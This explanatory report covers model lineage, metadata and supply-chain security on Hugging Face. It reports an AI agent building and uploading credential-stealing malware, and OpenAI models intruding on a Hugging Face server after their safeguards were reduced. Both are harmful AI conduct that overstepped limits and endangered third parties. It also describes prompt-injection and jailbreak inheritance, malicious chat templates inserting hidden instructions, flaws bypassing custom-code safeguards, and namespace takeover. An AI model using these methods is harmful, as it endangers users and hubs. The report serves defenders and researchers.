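| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | True parent ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| TransE, as Podstawski reran it | 0.549 | 44.2% |
| Reading names in the card | 0.542 | 54.2% |
| Names from the card first, then TransE | 0.831 | |

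Reading the card nearly matched the trained method overall and ranked the right parent first more often. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, so they must often succeed on different models. Podstawski concludes that the test partly measures how well a method extracts information from the card, and that future versions should hide the names or report a score for reading the card alone as a comparison.

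The 54% doesn't measure how often the text would reveal a parent when the field is empty. The test covers only models whose parent was already recorded, because the results had to be checked against a known answer. The people who uploaded those models, or their software, had usually declared the parent, and were probably more likely to mention it in the text too. A name in the text can also belong to a competitor or a model used for comparison.

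The audit also found that correct lineage data can get lost after collection. HuggingBench includes four graphs of facts about models, datasets and apps, for programs that recommend them to users. These programs match items by number, so item 17166 in the list of users' likes is treated as item 17166 in the graph. In three of the four graphs the numbering was different, so the programs attached the facts to the wrong items or lost them. For example, the language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct had 153 facts in one graph, including a link to a quantized relative, but the programs replaced them with an unrelated app's single fact.

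Each file had passed 34 checks for problems such as duplicate names and out-of-range numbers. Podstawski found the error only when he matched the files by name. After he corrected the numbering, every recommendation method that used the graphs improved by 4% to 73% on the main measure.

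## What goes wrong for downstream users

Developers who build on a model with bad records may inherit a fault from a parent model they didn't know about, break a licence term that somebody dropped earlier in the chain, or run software that acts on a false entry in the package. Correct metadata would prevent some of this harm, but in other cases it would only help people respond faster.

### Faults that pass from parent to child

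A parent model's test results are useful to a child model's users only if the two models behave alike. After mapping the declared parents on Hugging Face, Chen and colleagues tested whether they do, using 105 parent-child pairs of popular language models. They measured how often each model wrote text that was unfaithful to a news article (hallucination, 10,000 passages), complied with harmful requests it should refuse (jailbreaks, 520 cases), and obeyed instructions planted in a text it was processing (prompt injection, 4,900 cases).

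The comparison of fine-tuned models started with the 100 most-downloaded parent-child pairs and excluded 25 in which either model lacked a prompt template. The table gives the median change from parent to child in percentage points, and the range where reported.

| How the child was made | Pairs | Hallucination | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 16 | 0 (−1 to 0) | −4 (−9 to +1) | 0 (−8 to +3) |
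| Full fine-tuning | 19 | −6 (−21 to +7) | −3 (−15 to +36) | +22 (+16 to +36) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0 | −2 | +11 |

A model with an adapter behaves much like its parent, so it probably has the parent's weaknesses too. However, the reported ranges seem to leave out outliers, and even adapters had several for prompt injection. Full fine-tuning made prompt injection a good deal worse, so anyone relying on the parent's results would have underestimated that risk. Chen and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning amplifies risks in general, but their numbers support this only for prompt injection. Hallucination fell in the typical pair of parent and fine-tuned model, while jailbreak risk rose in some pairs and fell in others.

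The study used models that people happened to publish rather than a controlled experiment. Developers who choose full fine-tuning may also use different data or have different aims, so the method may not have caused the increase. The paper's formula for the hallucination rate also contains a mistake, because it counts the faithful passages instead of the unfaithful ones. This is probably just a writing error, but if the researchers calculated the rate that way, all their hallucination results are reversed.

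To study quantization, Chen and colleagues compared four parent models with copies at 8, 4 and 2 bits. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly resembled their parents. At 2 bits, hallucination tended to rise, while the success rates of jailbreaks and prompt injections often fell sharply. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that 2-bit copies are easier to jailbreak, which contradicts these results. The drop in successful attacks doesn't necessarily make a 2-bit model safer, because a badly damaged model may be unable to follow any instruction. The changes were largest in two small models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. Both belong to the Sailor family, so we can't tell whether size or family explains the difference.

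Merged models were the hardest to predict. In eight merges, the merged model's risk was usually close to that of its best or worst parent, and rarely close to the parents' average. Two merges hallucinated about as little as their better parent, while another was about as bad as its worse parent. Five of the eight came from the Qwen2.5 series, so other families may behave differently.

Most of these tests cover a single step between popular, relatively well-documented models. The researchers also tested six longer chains and report the same patterns in most of them.

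A correct parent entry would have told users which model's test results to look up, though it would not have changed any of these rates. Those results are a good start for evaluating an adapter but not enough for a merge or a full fine-tune. Having them could still save users a lot of money, since practitioners interviewed for the study said most users can't afford thorough testing.

### Flagged models and recalls

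Some packages have a security problem, such as a file that can run harmful code when it loads. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The flags cover harmful code in saved files, backdoors built into the network's structure, and unsafe operations that run when the model is used.

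| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Declared parents of other models | 136 | 419 children |
| Web apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

A repository can name a model that nobody runs. The most frequently mentioned model, found in 350 repositories, is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The scanner's flags may also be wrong. But for a smaller set of files, the researchers examined how the code loaded the models, and found 553 places where it loaded a flagged model in a way that the reported weakness could affect. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a check of where the model came from or whether its files had changed.

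Of the 419 children, 43 (about 10%) had flags of their own, compared with at most about 1.2% of the 1.4 million repositories Protect AI had scanned by April 2025. But the most common kind of harmful code is in the saved file, not the learned weights, so a child saved in a new SafeTensors file would not contain it. The children may have more flags simply because their makers kept using the older file format. In the family of one sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, only 4 of 24 fine-tuned models had switched to SafeTensors.

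Of the flagged models, 3,765 declared a parent, and according to the paper's text, only 57 of those had a flagged parent. If so, most of the weaknesses came from the child models' own files. But the paper's table could also mean that 57 of the 530 distinct parents were flagged, and those parents might account for many more than 57 children. Either way, developers have to load a flagged model to fine-tune it, so harmful code can run on their machines even if the child they publish is clean.

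Suppose the hub wants to recall a dangerous parent and warn everyone who built on it. It can find only the 419 children whose uploaders declared that parent. If uploaders declared only 69% of true parents, as in Chen and colleagues' audit, there would be about 607 children, and the recall would miss nearly 190 of them along with everything built on those. The cards also don't list the parent's revision, so if an attacker had tampered with the parent for only one week, the hub could not tell from the cards which children came from that week's files.

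Warnings about a model don't automatically reach the models derived from it either. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these warnings stay on the flagged model's page, while ordinary software has tools such as Dependabot, which compares a project's dependencies with published warnings and alerts its developers. Equivalent tools for models don't exist yet or are immature.

Complete lineage would make a recall faster and more thorough, but it would have prevented little of the use of flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues found. The flags were already public, and developers either didn't see them or used the models anyway. Some of the code may also be older than the warnings. The researchers suggest that download software should warn users or ask for approval before it fetches a flagged model, which seems more likely to stop a bad download than adding more information to a model card.

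### Licence terms that get lost

Correcting a licence record can prevent harm directly, because users who see the right terms can follow them. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, collected 760,460 Hugging Face models in July 2024. Only 37.8% had a licence that software could read. They then compared the licences in 274,104 parent-child pairs and found that they differed in 66,460 (24%).

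| Difference between parent and child | Pairs | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Both have licences, but none in common | 36,441 | 54.8% |
| Only the parent has a licence | 19,435 | 29.2% |
| Only the child has a licence | 10,548 | 15.9% |
| The child adds or removes one of several licences | 36 | 0.05% |

Many of these differences are harmless. Apache 2.0 generally lets developers release modified versions under stricter terms, and 7,427 pairs went from Apache 2.0 to a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Another 2,803 pairs switched between "llama3" and "other". Some of those probably have the same licence under two labels, because the researchers found models marked "other" that were under Meta's Llama 3 licence.

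The more worrying cases are the 11,001 pairs in which the parent's licence forbids commercial use but the child has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows it. In another 1,444 pairs, the child has a Creative Commons licence without the parent's non-commercial term. Together these make up 19% of the licence differences and 4.5% of all pairs. Stalnaker and colleagues report that the Apache group alone makes up 30.19% of all differences, but that is its share of the 36,441 pairs with no licence in common, and its share of all differences is 16.6%. A further problem is that 1,180 children have a parent whose licence forbids derivatives, so the licence doesn't permit these children if a fine-tuned model counts as a derivative.

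A licence term dropped from one model is easy to miss further down the chain. Suppose model A's licence forbids commercial use, somebody fine-tunes A into model B and labels it Apache 2.0, and model C is derived from B and keeps that label. A company that compares C with its parent finds matching licences. It has to check A to find the problem, and it can't do that if B's model card doesn't name A.

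Software can check the licences along a whole chain of models if the links between the models are recorded. Ajibode and colleagues compare the licences of neighbouring models in each chain and flag suspicious changes, such as a licence that restricts harmful uses followed by one that doesn't. Some licence labels are still too vague to compare because uploaders leave out the version number.

Users can't always tell from an accurate list of licences which terms apply. Stalnaker and colleagues found 48 models labelled with both Apache 2.0 and a non-commercial licence. The hub has no way to indicate whether users must obey both or may choose one. The researchers traced the most downloaded of these models to a merge of two parents, one under each licence, so both sets of terms presumably apply. A user who assumes they can choose could wrongly conclude that commercial use is allowed.

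Users have to work out even more for themselves when a model's licence is labelled "other". In a random sample of 25 models with that label, ten had an empty model card and two had empty licence files. One uploader, TheBloke, took more care than most when he republished a model built on Llama 2 whose maker had listed its licence as "other". He kept that label, added Meta's terms, and asked Hugging Face how to handle two licences, but Hugging Face had no official position.

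The Llama 3 licence requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama 3", but Stalnaker and colleagues found only 473 correct names among 3,335 models (14.2%). They may have searched only for "llama3" as one word. If so, they missed names that begin with "Llama-3", and the true share is higher. Still, more than a quarter of the names didn't contain "llama" at all.

More recent studies suggest that restrictions often get lost. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to shift from commercial terms towards permissive and copyleft ones as new models are derived from earlier ones. Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses, but it most often changes to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which do not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 17.8% of models have custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and another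 3.4% are Gemma models with a separate policy.

Licence restrictions seem to be lost more often when a model ends up in an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application had a permissive licence without the model's restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that licences written specifically for machine learning are kept in only 4.2% of such links.

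Jewitt and colleagues call their result "systemic non-compliance", but that may be too strong, because an application's licence often covers only its own code. If the program downloads the model separately, the model's licence can still apply to the weights, whatever the licence on the code permits. Users may see a permissive licence on the project and wrongly assume it covers the weights too. Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype with almost 200 licence rules, which they report can solve 86.4% of the conflicts they found in applications.

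Training data can also carry licence obligations, but most users can't check them because only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in metadata, according to *Don't Trust the Label*. It is also uncertain whether those licences bind the model. Stalnaker and colleagues stress that many legal questions about copyright and AI models remain open, and that developers often give licences a low priority because enforcement is limited. These studies count possible licence conflicts, not lawsuits or financial losses.

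Correct licence and parent fields would probably prevent many honest mistakes, since a company that sees a ban on commercial use can pick another model. Correct fields wouldn't stop someone who removes the ban on purpose. For rights holders who need more certainty, *Don't Trust the Label* recommends contracts or gated access, where users must accept the terms before downloading.

### Metadata that software acts on

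A licence field informs people, and changing it does not affect how the model runs. Other metadata entries are instructions that software follows.

| Entry | Who uses it | What a false value can do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, accuracy, training data | Mainly people | Lead to a bad choice |
| Network type and layer sizes | Loading software | Stop the model from loading or build the wrong network |
| Reference to program code | Loading software | Run unwanted code on the user's machine |
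| Chat template | Software that prepares prompts | Change every message the model receives |

The line between the two can shift. A parent's name is descriptive in a model card but operative in an adapter's configuration.

A chat template formats a conversation before the model reads it, for instance by adding markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Chat models learn from text in a particular format and may do worse with any other. Of the 311 popular text models in Chen and colleagues' sample that support a template, 105 (34%) didn't provide one. Users of those models have to guess the format, and a wrong guess can lower the quality of the answers and weaken the model's resistance to prompt injection. A malicious template could also insert hidden instructions into every conversation without changing the original developer's weights.

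Configuration files can do more damage because, when a package includes its own code, they can name the file to run. Hugging Face's loading software is supposed to refuse such code unless the user explicitly allows it. In 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in two of the company's main libraries that let a malicious package bypass this safeguard.

A flaw in the Transformers library meant that a single entry in the configuration file could make the library run an attacker's code without a warning, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. Releases from 29 August 2025 had the flaw until a fixed version came out on 4 March 2026. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. The number of people at risk was certainly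 much smaller, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly.

It was smaller still if Pluto Security is right that the attack worked only with an optional extra package installed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw as affecting every version before the fix, not only the releases Pluto lists. Pluto found the flaw and gives a more specific account, so its version is probably more accurate. The advice to users is to upgrade in either case.

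The other flaws were in diffusers, a library for image, video and audio generators with around 7 million downloads a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes three officially numbered vulnerabilities, one of which covers three variants that another researcher reported. All three vulnerabilities arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could get code past the check. Zaban and Shani reported their findings on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a fixed version on 30 April. Their report mentions no attacks that used the flaws.

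Correct metadata would not have prevented such an attack, because the attacker writes the metadata. The fix was to repair the software. Pinning a commit would have helped against one of the diffusers flaws, which relied on the package changing between two downloads, but not if the pinned files were already malicious. Good records would be more useful after an attack, when a company that had logged the commit of every package it loaded could check which machines had fetched a malicious one.

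Zaban and Shani argue that the underlying mistake is to treat files from model hubs as passive data. Hugging Face's own systems had a similar weakness in July 2026, when a malicious dataset ran code on one of its servers and the intruder then collected passwords and keys. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible and that it had reduced their safeguards for an evaluation. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the intrusion produced more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

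An attacker who can persuade users to allow custom code doesn't need a flaw in the library. On 24 November 2026, a new account published a package that looked like a tuned version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model but was built to steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog, which has high confidence that an AI agent built and uploaded the package. The agent tested it on its own machine seconds after the upload and accidentally published its own keys. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

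Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a supposed Mistral model. This package had no weights, so scanners that look for harmful code in weight files had nothing to examine. Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of real victims. Nine of the 13 were unconvincing, malformed packages that the agent had used for testing.

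The two fake models had false names, but the configuration entries that led to the harmful code correctly identified the files for the loading software to run. Checking the fields for consistency would not have exposed either model. Simply checking whether the package contained the weights indicated by its name would have caught the second one before anyone loaded it.

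## Following a model across hubs

Hugging Face can disable a package on its own site, but copies may remain on other hubs and on users' computers. To find them, someone has to decide when two packages are the same model. A shared name is weak evidence because whoever makes a copy chooses its name.

### Four kinds of copy

File hashes are better evidence. SHA-256, a common kind, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Identical files always produce the same string, and different files practically never do. A commit hash depends on the whole package, its history, and who made the commit and when, so it can differ even when the files are identical.

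Suppose a user finds four copies of `acme/ticket-sorter`, the invented model that two teams loaded in an earlier example. The first is a mirror of the whole Git repository. The second contains files that somebody downloaded and uploaded again under a new account. The third is a conversion to a different file format, and the fourth is a quantized version. The table shows what each copy shares with the original, assuming the user runs them all with the same settings.

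| Copy | Name | SHA-256 of the weight file | Commit hash | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mirror | Account may differ | Same | Same | Same |
| Re-upload | Account differs, and often the rest | Same | Different | Same, if it includes every file |
| Format conversion | Often gains a suffix | Different | Different | Nearly the same |
| Quantized copy | Often gains a suffix | Different | Different | Similar, but less so with fewer bits |

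Which of these count as the same model depends on the purpose. Someone repeating an experiment needs one of the first two, while anyone tracing a fault that the model learned in training should look at all four.

Separate copies of a model also tend to diverge. In the forum thread *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded to my organization?*, a user wanted his models to appear under both his own account and his organisation's. He learned that renaming a package makes Hugging Face redirect the old address to the new one, while a duplication tool creates a second package. A correction to either copy then doesn't reach the other unless somebody copies it over.

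A matching hash for the weight file also covers the chat template in some formats but not in others. A GGUF file contains the template as well as the weights, whereas Safetensors packages keep the template in a separate file, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Two Safetensors packages can therefore have identical weight files but behave differently because their templates differ. With GGUF, changing the template changes the file's hash.

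Different hashes don't prove that the weights differ, either. Programs that run GGUF files ignore anything after the last block of weights, so extra data there changes the hash without affecting the model. The Safetensors loader rejects files with such extra data. To compare files in different formats, a user can load both and compare the arrays of numbers inside. If the conversion kept the same precision, the numbers should match, though the converter may have renamed or rearranged the arrays.

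That comparison doesn't work for a quantized copy, because rounding destroys information. Suppose a block of weights lies between −0.75 and 0.75. Four bits allow 16 values, here 0.1 apart, so weights of 0.337 and 0.341 both become 0.35, and nobody can tell from the copy which one the original had. A user who has the original can repeat the quantization and compare the result with the copy. This requires the same tool, version and settings, and sometimes other inputs such as the importance matrix that Unsloth published for its Qwen copy.

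### GitHub and Hugging Face out of step

Many developers keep a model's training code on GitHub and publish its weights on Hugging Face, so either can be updated without the other.

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, studied 904 popular language models and their 325 GitHub repositories. They grouped models from the same repository into a family, and collected about 140,000 commits from GitHub and 17,000 from Hugging Face. Finding the right repository was hard. Their script found a matching GitHub link in the model cards of only 32,149 of 388,444 models (8.3%), although it missed links that contained neither the owner's name nor the model's.

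The researchers divided time into two-week periods and recorded where each family's activity began. Activity started on GitHub in 56% of families, on Hugging Face in 20.9%, and on both within the same period in 23.1%. They then sorted the families into eight patterns by how often commits occurred and whether the active periods on the two sites overlapped.

| Pattern | Activity on the two sites | Share of families | Average delay in days |
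|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Regular, with full overlap | 2.5% | 0.9 |
| Intermittent | Irregular, with full overlap | 7–10% | 1.2 |
| Rare | Few active periods on one site, all overlapping | 14.2% | Not given |
| Dense partial | A scattered phase and a well-coordinated one | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Disperse | Irregular, with some overlap | 39.4% | 19 |
| Sparse | Few and brief, with some overlap | 15.4% | 27 |
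| Rare disjoint | Few, with no overlap | 9.2% | 109 |
| Sporadic disjoint | Irregular, with no overlap | 7–10% | 127 |

The paper's text doesn't give totals for the intermittent pattern or the two disjoint ones, so their shares here are calculated from its other percentages. In the most common pattern, disperse, work on GitHub often winds down while updates to the Hugging Face packages continue. It accounts for 15.5% of the youngest families and 60% of the oldest.

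Families that started on GitHub showed activity on Hugging Face an average of 15.8 days later, and those that started on Hugging Face showed activity on GitHub an average of 22.4 days later. The researchers compared only the dates of commits, so these figures don't measure how long a change takes to reach the other site, although the paper sometimes describes them that way. If a developer corrects the tokenizer on GitHub and fixes a typo in the model card on Hugging Face a day later, the delay counts as one day even though the correction never reached Hugging Face. Ajibode and colleagues therefore call their delays a lower bound, but they are not a lower bound on harm, because many changes on one site are irrelevant to the other.

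To see which changes matter, the researchers read 80 commits made on GitHub while the matching Hugging Face packages had been inactive for at least three months. Most, such as a code reorganisation that left the model unchanged, didn't need copying to Hugging Face. They thought several others should have been copied, including tokenizer corrections, but they don't say how many.

Some of those examples are doubtful. One is a fix to ChatGLM2's tokenizer in the repository for FastChat, a program that runs chat models from many organisations. ChatGLM2 comes from a different developer, so FastChat's owners may have had nothing to fix in their own packages.

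A user who downloads a model from the outdated hub may get one affected by an error already fixed on the other. This may have happened with AraBERT, an Arabic language model. On 12 March 2020, its developers corrected the training code on GitHub, which had used a fixed number of training steps instead of the number the user set. They next updated the weights on Hugging Face on 7 July, 117 days later, without indicating whether the update included the correction. Anyone who downloaded the model in between may have received weights from the faulty code. It is also possible that the developers trained the published weights with the right number of steps, so the error never affected them. Users can't tell which, because nothing links the weight file to a commit of the training code.

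People who rely on GitHub have the opposite problem. They may read old instructions or try to reproduce a model with code that has changed since its training. Ajibode and colleagues recommend that developers record the GitHub commit that produced each set of weights alongside those weights. This takes almost no effort. They also suggest software that rebuilds the model when the training code changes, which could be expensive for a large model.

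The researchers also report that families with more contributors are less well synchronized, with a correlation of −0.97 for GitHub. But their medians show the opposite, with 48.5 GitHub contributors for families in the frequent pattern, 5 for the disperse pattern and 3 for the sparse one. They may have reversed a scale somewhere, so the correlation is not a good reason to keep teams small.

### When someone else takes over the name

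The copies discussed so far came from people who had the original files. A package can also have the same name as the original but contain something else entirely. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how this could happen on Hugging Face. Both authors work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Once an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name. The new owner could then create a package with the old name, and every program that requested the model by name would download the new files.

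If an owner deletes an account and its models together, downloads fail until somebody registers the name again, so users have a chance to notice. But when one company buys another, moves the acquired models to its own account and deletes the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, and downloads keep working. If an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates a model there, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's files without any interruption.

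Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* restricts who can move a package. For example, moving one between organisations requires administrator rights in the first and at least write access in the second. These rules protect packages that still have an owner, but not names that owners no longer use.

GitHub has a similar weakness. Its *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse a renamed repository's old name, because this breaks the redirect. But GitHub doesn't redirect requests for actions, which are reusable pieces of code that run automatically in other people's projects, so a project that uses an action's old name stops with an error. This is less convenient, but somebody has to check the new address before the code runs again.

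Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in three commercial catalogues that offer models from Hugging Face. They took over one name listed in each of two of these catalogues and got their own harmless test code to run.

| Catalogue | What the researchers showed | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Vertex AI | Their code ran in an isolated environment with limited access | Daily scans that block models whose author no longer exists |
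| Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry | Their code ran with the permissions of the customer's deployment | None |
| Google's Kaggle | Several listed models had names that anyone could register | None specific to Kaggle |

They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could register. They informed Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Their report mentions no change to how Hugging Face handles deleted names. It describes no real attack, so we don't know whether anyone else has used the method.

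Vertex AI showed a green check mark next to models that Google had verified as deployable. The mark was tied to the model's name, and deployment used whatever package had that name at the time. Google's daily scan detects unclaimed names, but an attacker who registers one between two scans could make the author appear to exist again. If Google stored the commit it had verified and deployed only that one, taking over the name wouldn't be enough to change the deployed files.

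A pinned commit protects individual developers in the same way. An attacker's new package has a different history, so it doesn't contain the requested commit and the download fails. The attacker could copy the original repository, including that commit, but requesting the commit would then return the original files. Checking each file's SHA-256 hash would also expose the replacement. Neither method helps someone who first records the commit or hash after the takeover.

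Both methods make a dangerous download fail, so Saraf and Balassiano also advise organisations with sensitive systems to keep their own scanned copy of the model. They recommend searching code for model names in unexpected places, such as default settings and comments.

### What gets lost in copying

Hubs record different things about a model's origin. Hugging Face records a commit history and the parent models that uploaders declare. Ollama, a service for downloading and running models locally, lists the SHA-256 hash of each model file in a manifest. Anyone can use the hash to look for an exact copy of a file without downloading it, but the hash doesn't show who trained the model. In 2022, NVIDIA NGC accepted models only from Nvidia's staff, so a model's presence there showed that Nvidia had published it, but not necessarily where its weights came from.

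Kaggle packages often include configuration files or performance figures, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Kaggle absorbed TensorFlow Hub in 2023. TensorFlow Hub's API still works, but developers now upload directly to Kaggle. An address in old code can therefore lead to a different hub from the one the code's author intended.

How much information survives a move between hubs depends mostly on where it was stored.

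| Record | Where it is stored | Copying only the weight file | Copying all the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template, GGUF | In the weight file | Survives | Survives |
| Chat template, Safetensors | In a separate file | Lost | Survives |
| Declared licence and parent | In the model card | Usually lost | Survives as text |
| Earlier revisions | In the Git history | Lost | Lost |
| Uploader's account, warnings and discussions | On the hub | Lost | Lost |

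Metadata that is kept when a model is copied to another hub may still not work there. The new hub may not use the `base_model` field, or may have an unrelated package with the parent model's name, because each hub registers account names separately. The `base_model` entry would be more useful if it also included the hub, the commit and the file hashes.

When a model is copied to another hub, the most harmful loss is probably the original hub's warnings. Hugging Face runs its own malware scan and also displays results from Protect AI and JFrog. If one of these scanners flags a package after it has been copied, users of the other hub see no warning unless that hub's own checks find the problem.

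### Finding copies of a removed model

Two cases show how well hashes work for recalling a model across hubs. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model packages on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF packages, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. These are not the fake Llama and Mistral packages that JFrog investigated that month. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five, but Ollama still offered one of the files, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Its Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

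The copy on Ollama had the same account name, `timdedid`, but its package name, `qwen3-1.7b-cyber`, didn't match any of the names on Hugging Face. KIberblick identified it by comparing the SHA-256 in Ollama's manifest with the one in Düzgün's report, without downloading the model. Ollama could have run the same comparison automatically if Hugging Face had sent it a list of hashes.

Such a list has to cover every revision. The uploader of two of the packages added malware on 22 and 24 November but did not change the chat templates to activate it until the 26th. GGUF files include the template, so this edit changed their hashes. A recall that listed only the newest hashes would miss earlier downloads that also contain the malware.

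The other case involves far more models. In May 2025, the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models made to recreate the likeness of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had used many of them to make sexual images of people without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had saved over 5,000 of the deleted models and uploaded them to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model".

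The reporter found these copies using a list of the deleted models, with their SHA-256 hashes and old addresses, from two researchers at the University of Zurich. He entered these details into a website that the people saving the models had built to help others find them. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found the copies. Hugging Face, which didn't respond to 404 Media's questions, could presumably have compared the hashes with its own files directly.

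The second hub also doesn't have to remove a model just because its hash matches. Civitai acted under pressure from payment companies, while Hugging Face's rules banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Hubs are more likely to agree about malware, so shared hash lists would probably work better for that.

Hashes match only exact copies, so anyone who wants to avoid a recall can change a single byte. Ordinary conversion and quantization also change the hash, even when nobody intends to hide the model. Investigators have to compare the weights themselves to find these altered copies.

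## Recovering lineage from the weights

Comparing weights can reveal a model's parent because converting or fine-tuning a model usually changes most of its weights only slightly. A weight fingerprint reduces each model to a compact summary, so comparisons take less computation. Unlike DARA, a weight fingerprint can also distinguish two networks with identical layers.

### Why fine-tuned weights stay close to the parent's

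Developers who train a model from scratch start with random weights and adjust them over a very large amount of data. Fine-tuning starts from this parent model's finished weights and usually takes much less time, so most of them barely change.

Two models trained from scratch don't resemble each other in this way, even if their developers used the same data. A layer contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one intermediate number. Reordering the units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, and the order a network ends up with depends on its random starting values.

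*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Some combined changes to a network's weights, such as rotating all its internal channels together, don't affect its output or its training error, so training doesn't make them and that part of the starting values stays as it was. This is exact only for idealised training methods, and AdamW isn't quite one of them. Even so, the trace of the starting values survived trillions of tokens of further training with AdamW.

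They also trained four small models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed had clearly related weights even when the data differed, while those with different seeds had no significant match even when the data was the same.

### From a similarity score to a test

A simple measure of similarity is the cosine. It treats each model's weights as one long list, multiplies matching entries, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

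cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose a parent model has just three weights, (1, 0, 2). A fine-tuned child with weights (1.1, 0.1, 1.9) has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the parent, while an unrelated model with weights (3, 4, 0) has 0.27. With millions of weights, unrelated models usually score close to zero. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

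Deciding how high a score must be to link two models requires a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the models started from independent random weights, and the p-value is the probability, if that is true, of a match at least as close as the one observed. A stricter threshold links fewer unrelated models (false positives) but misses more real links (false negatives).

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to test whether two models are independent, and calculate a p-value, without training new models. They shuffle one model's hidden units, which doesn't change its output. If the two models are independent, the original order should match the other model no better than a shuffled one does. If the original matches better than all of 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 0.01. A faster version pairs up the most similar units in the two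 models and checks whether the pairs are in the same order.

They tried this on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and known origins, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, which started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B.

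A check for false alarms used two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same data from different random starts. Four tests, each run at four stages of training, gave 16 p-values. One was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, can produce much smaller p-values. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's embedding table (which turns tokens into lists of numbers) onto the other's, and measures how closely that rotation resembles a simple reordering of the *n* channels. For a resemblance score *c*, which can be at most *n*, the p-value is approximately

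p ≈ n! × exp(−c²/2)

The factor *n*! accounts for all the reorderings that might have matched by chance. In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 channels, a new tokenizer and a blank embedding table, then continued training it. After 1.64 billion tokens, the score was 94.5, just short of the roughly 102 needed for significance. After 12.05 billion tokens, it was 325.9, which corresponds to a p-value of about 10^−20,806.

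A p-value this small rules out coincidence if the test's assumptions hold. The result is still much more likely to be wrong than the p-value suggests, because the software could have a bug or a file could be mislabelled. The p-value also doesn't show which of the two models came first.

### How modelDNA reads a model

Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA in July 2026 because earlier methods existed mainly as research code, which someone had to rerun by hand for each dispute. Their tool compares a model with a database of 37 base models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it downloads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB and takes around two minutes without a GPU.

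modelDNA can request only the parts of a Safetensors file it needs, because the file begins with a list of where each array is stored. It reads about 524,000 numbers from each large matrix, in 32 blocks of 16,384. A pseudo-random generator chooses the blocks, using a seed based on the matrix's role and layer. The positions also depend on the matrix's size, but not on its contents or the name its developer gave it.

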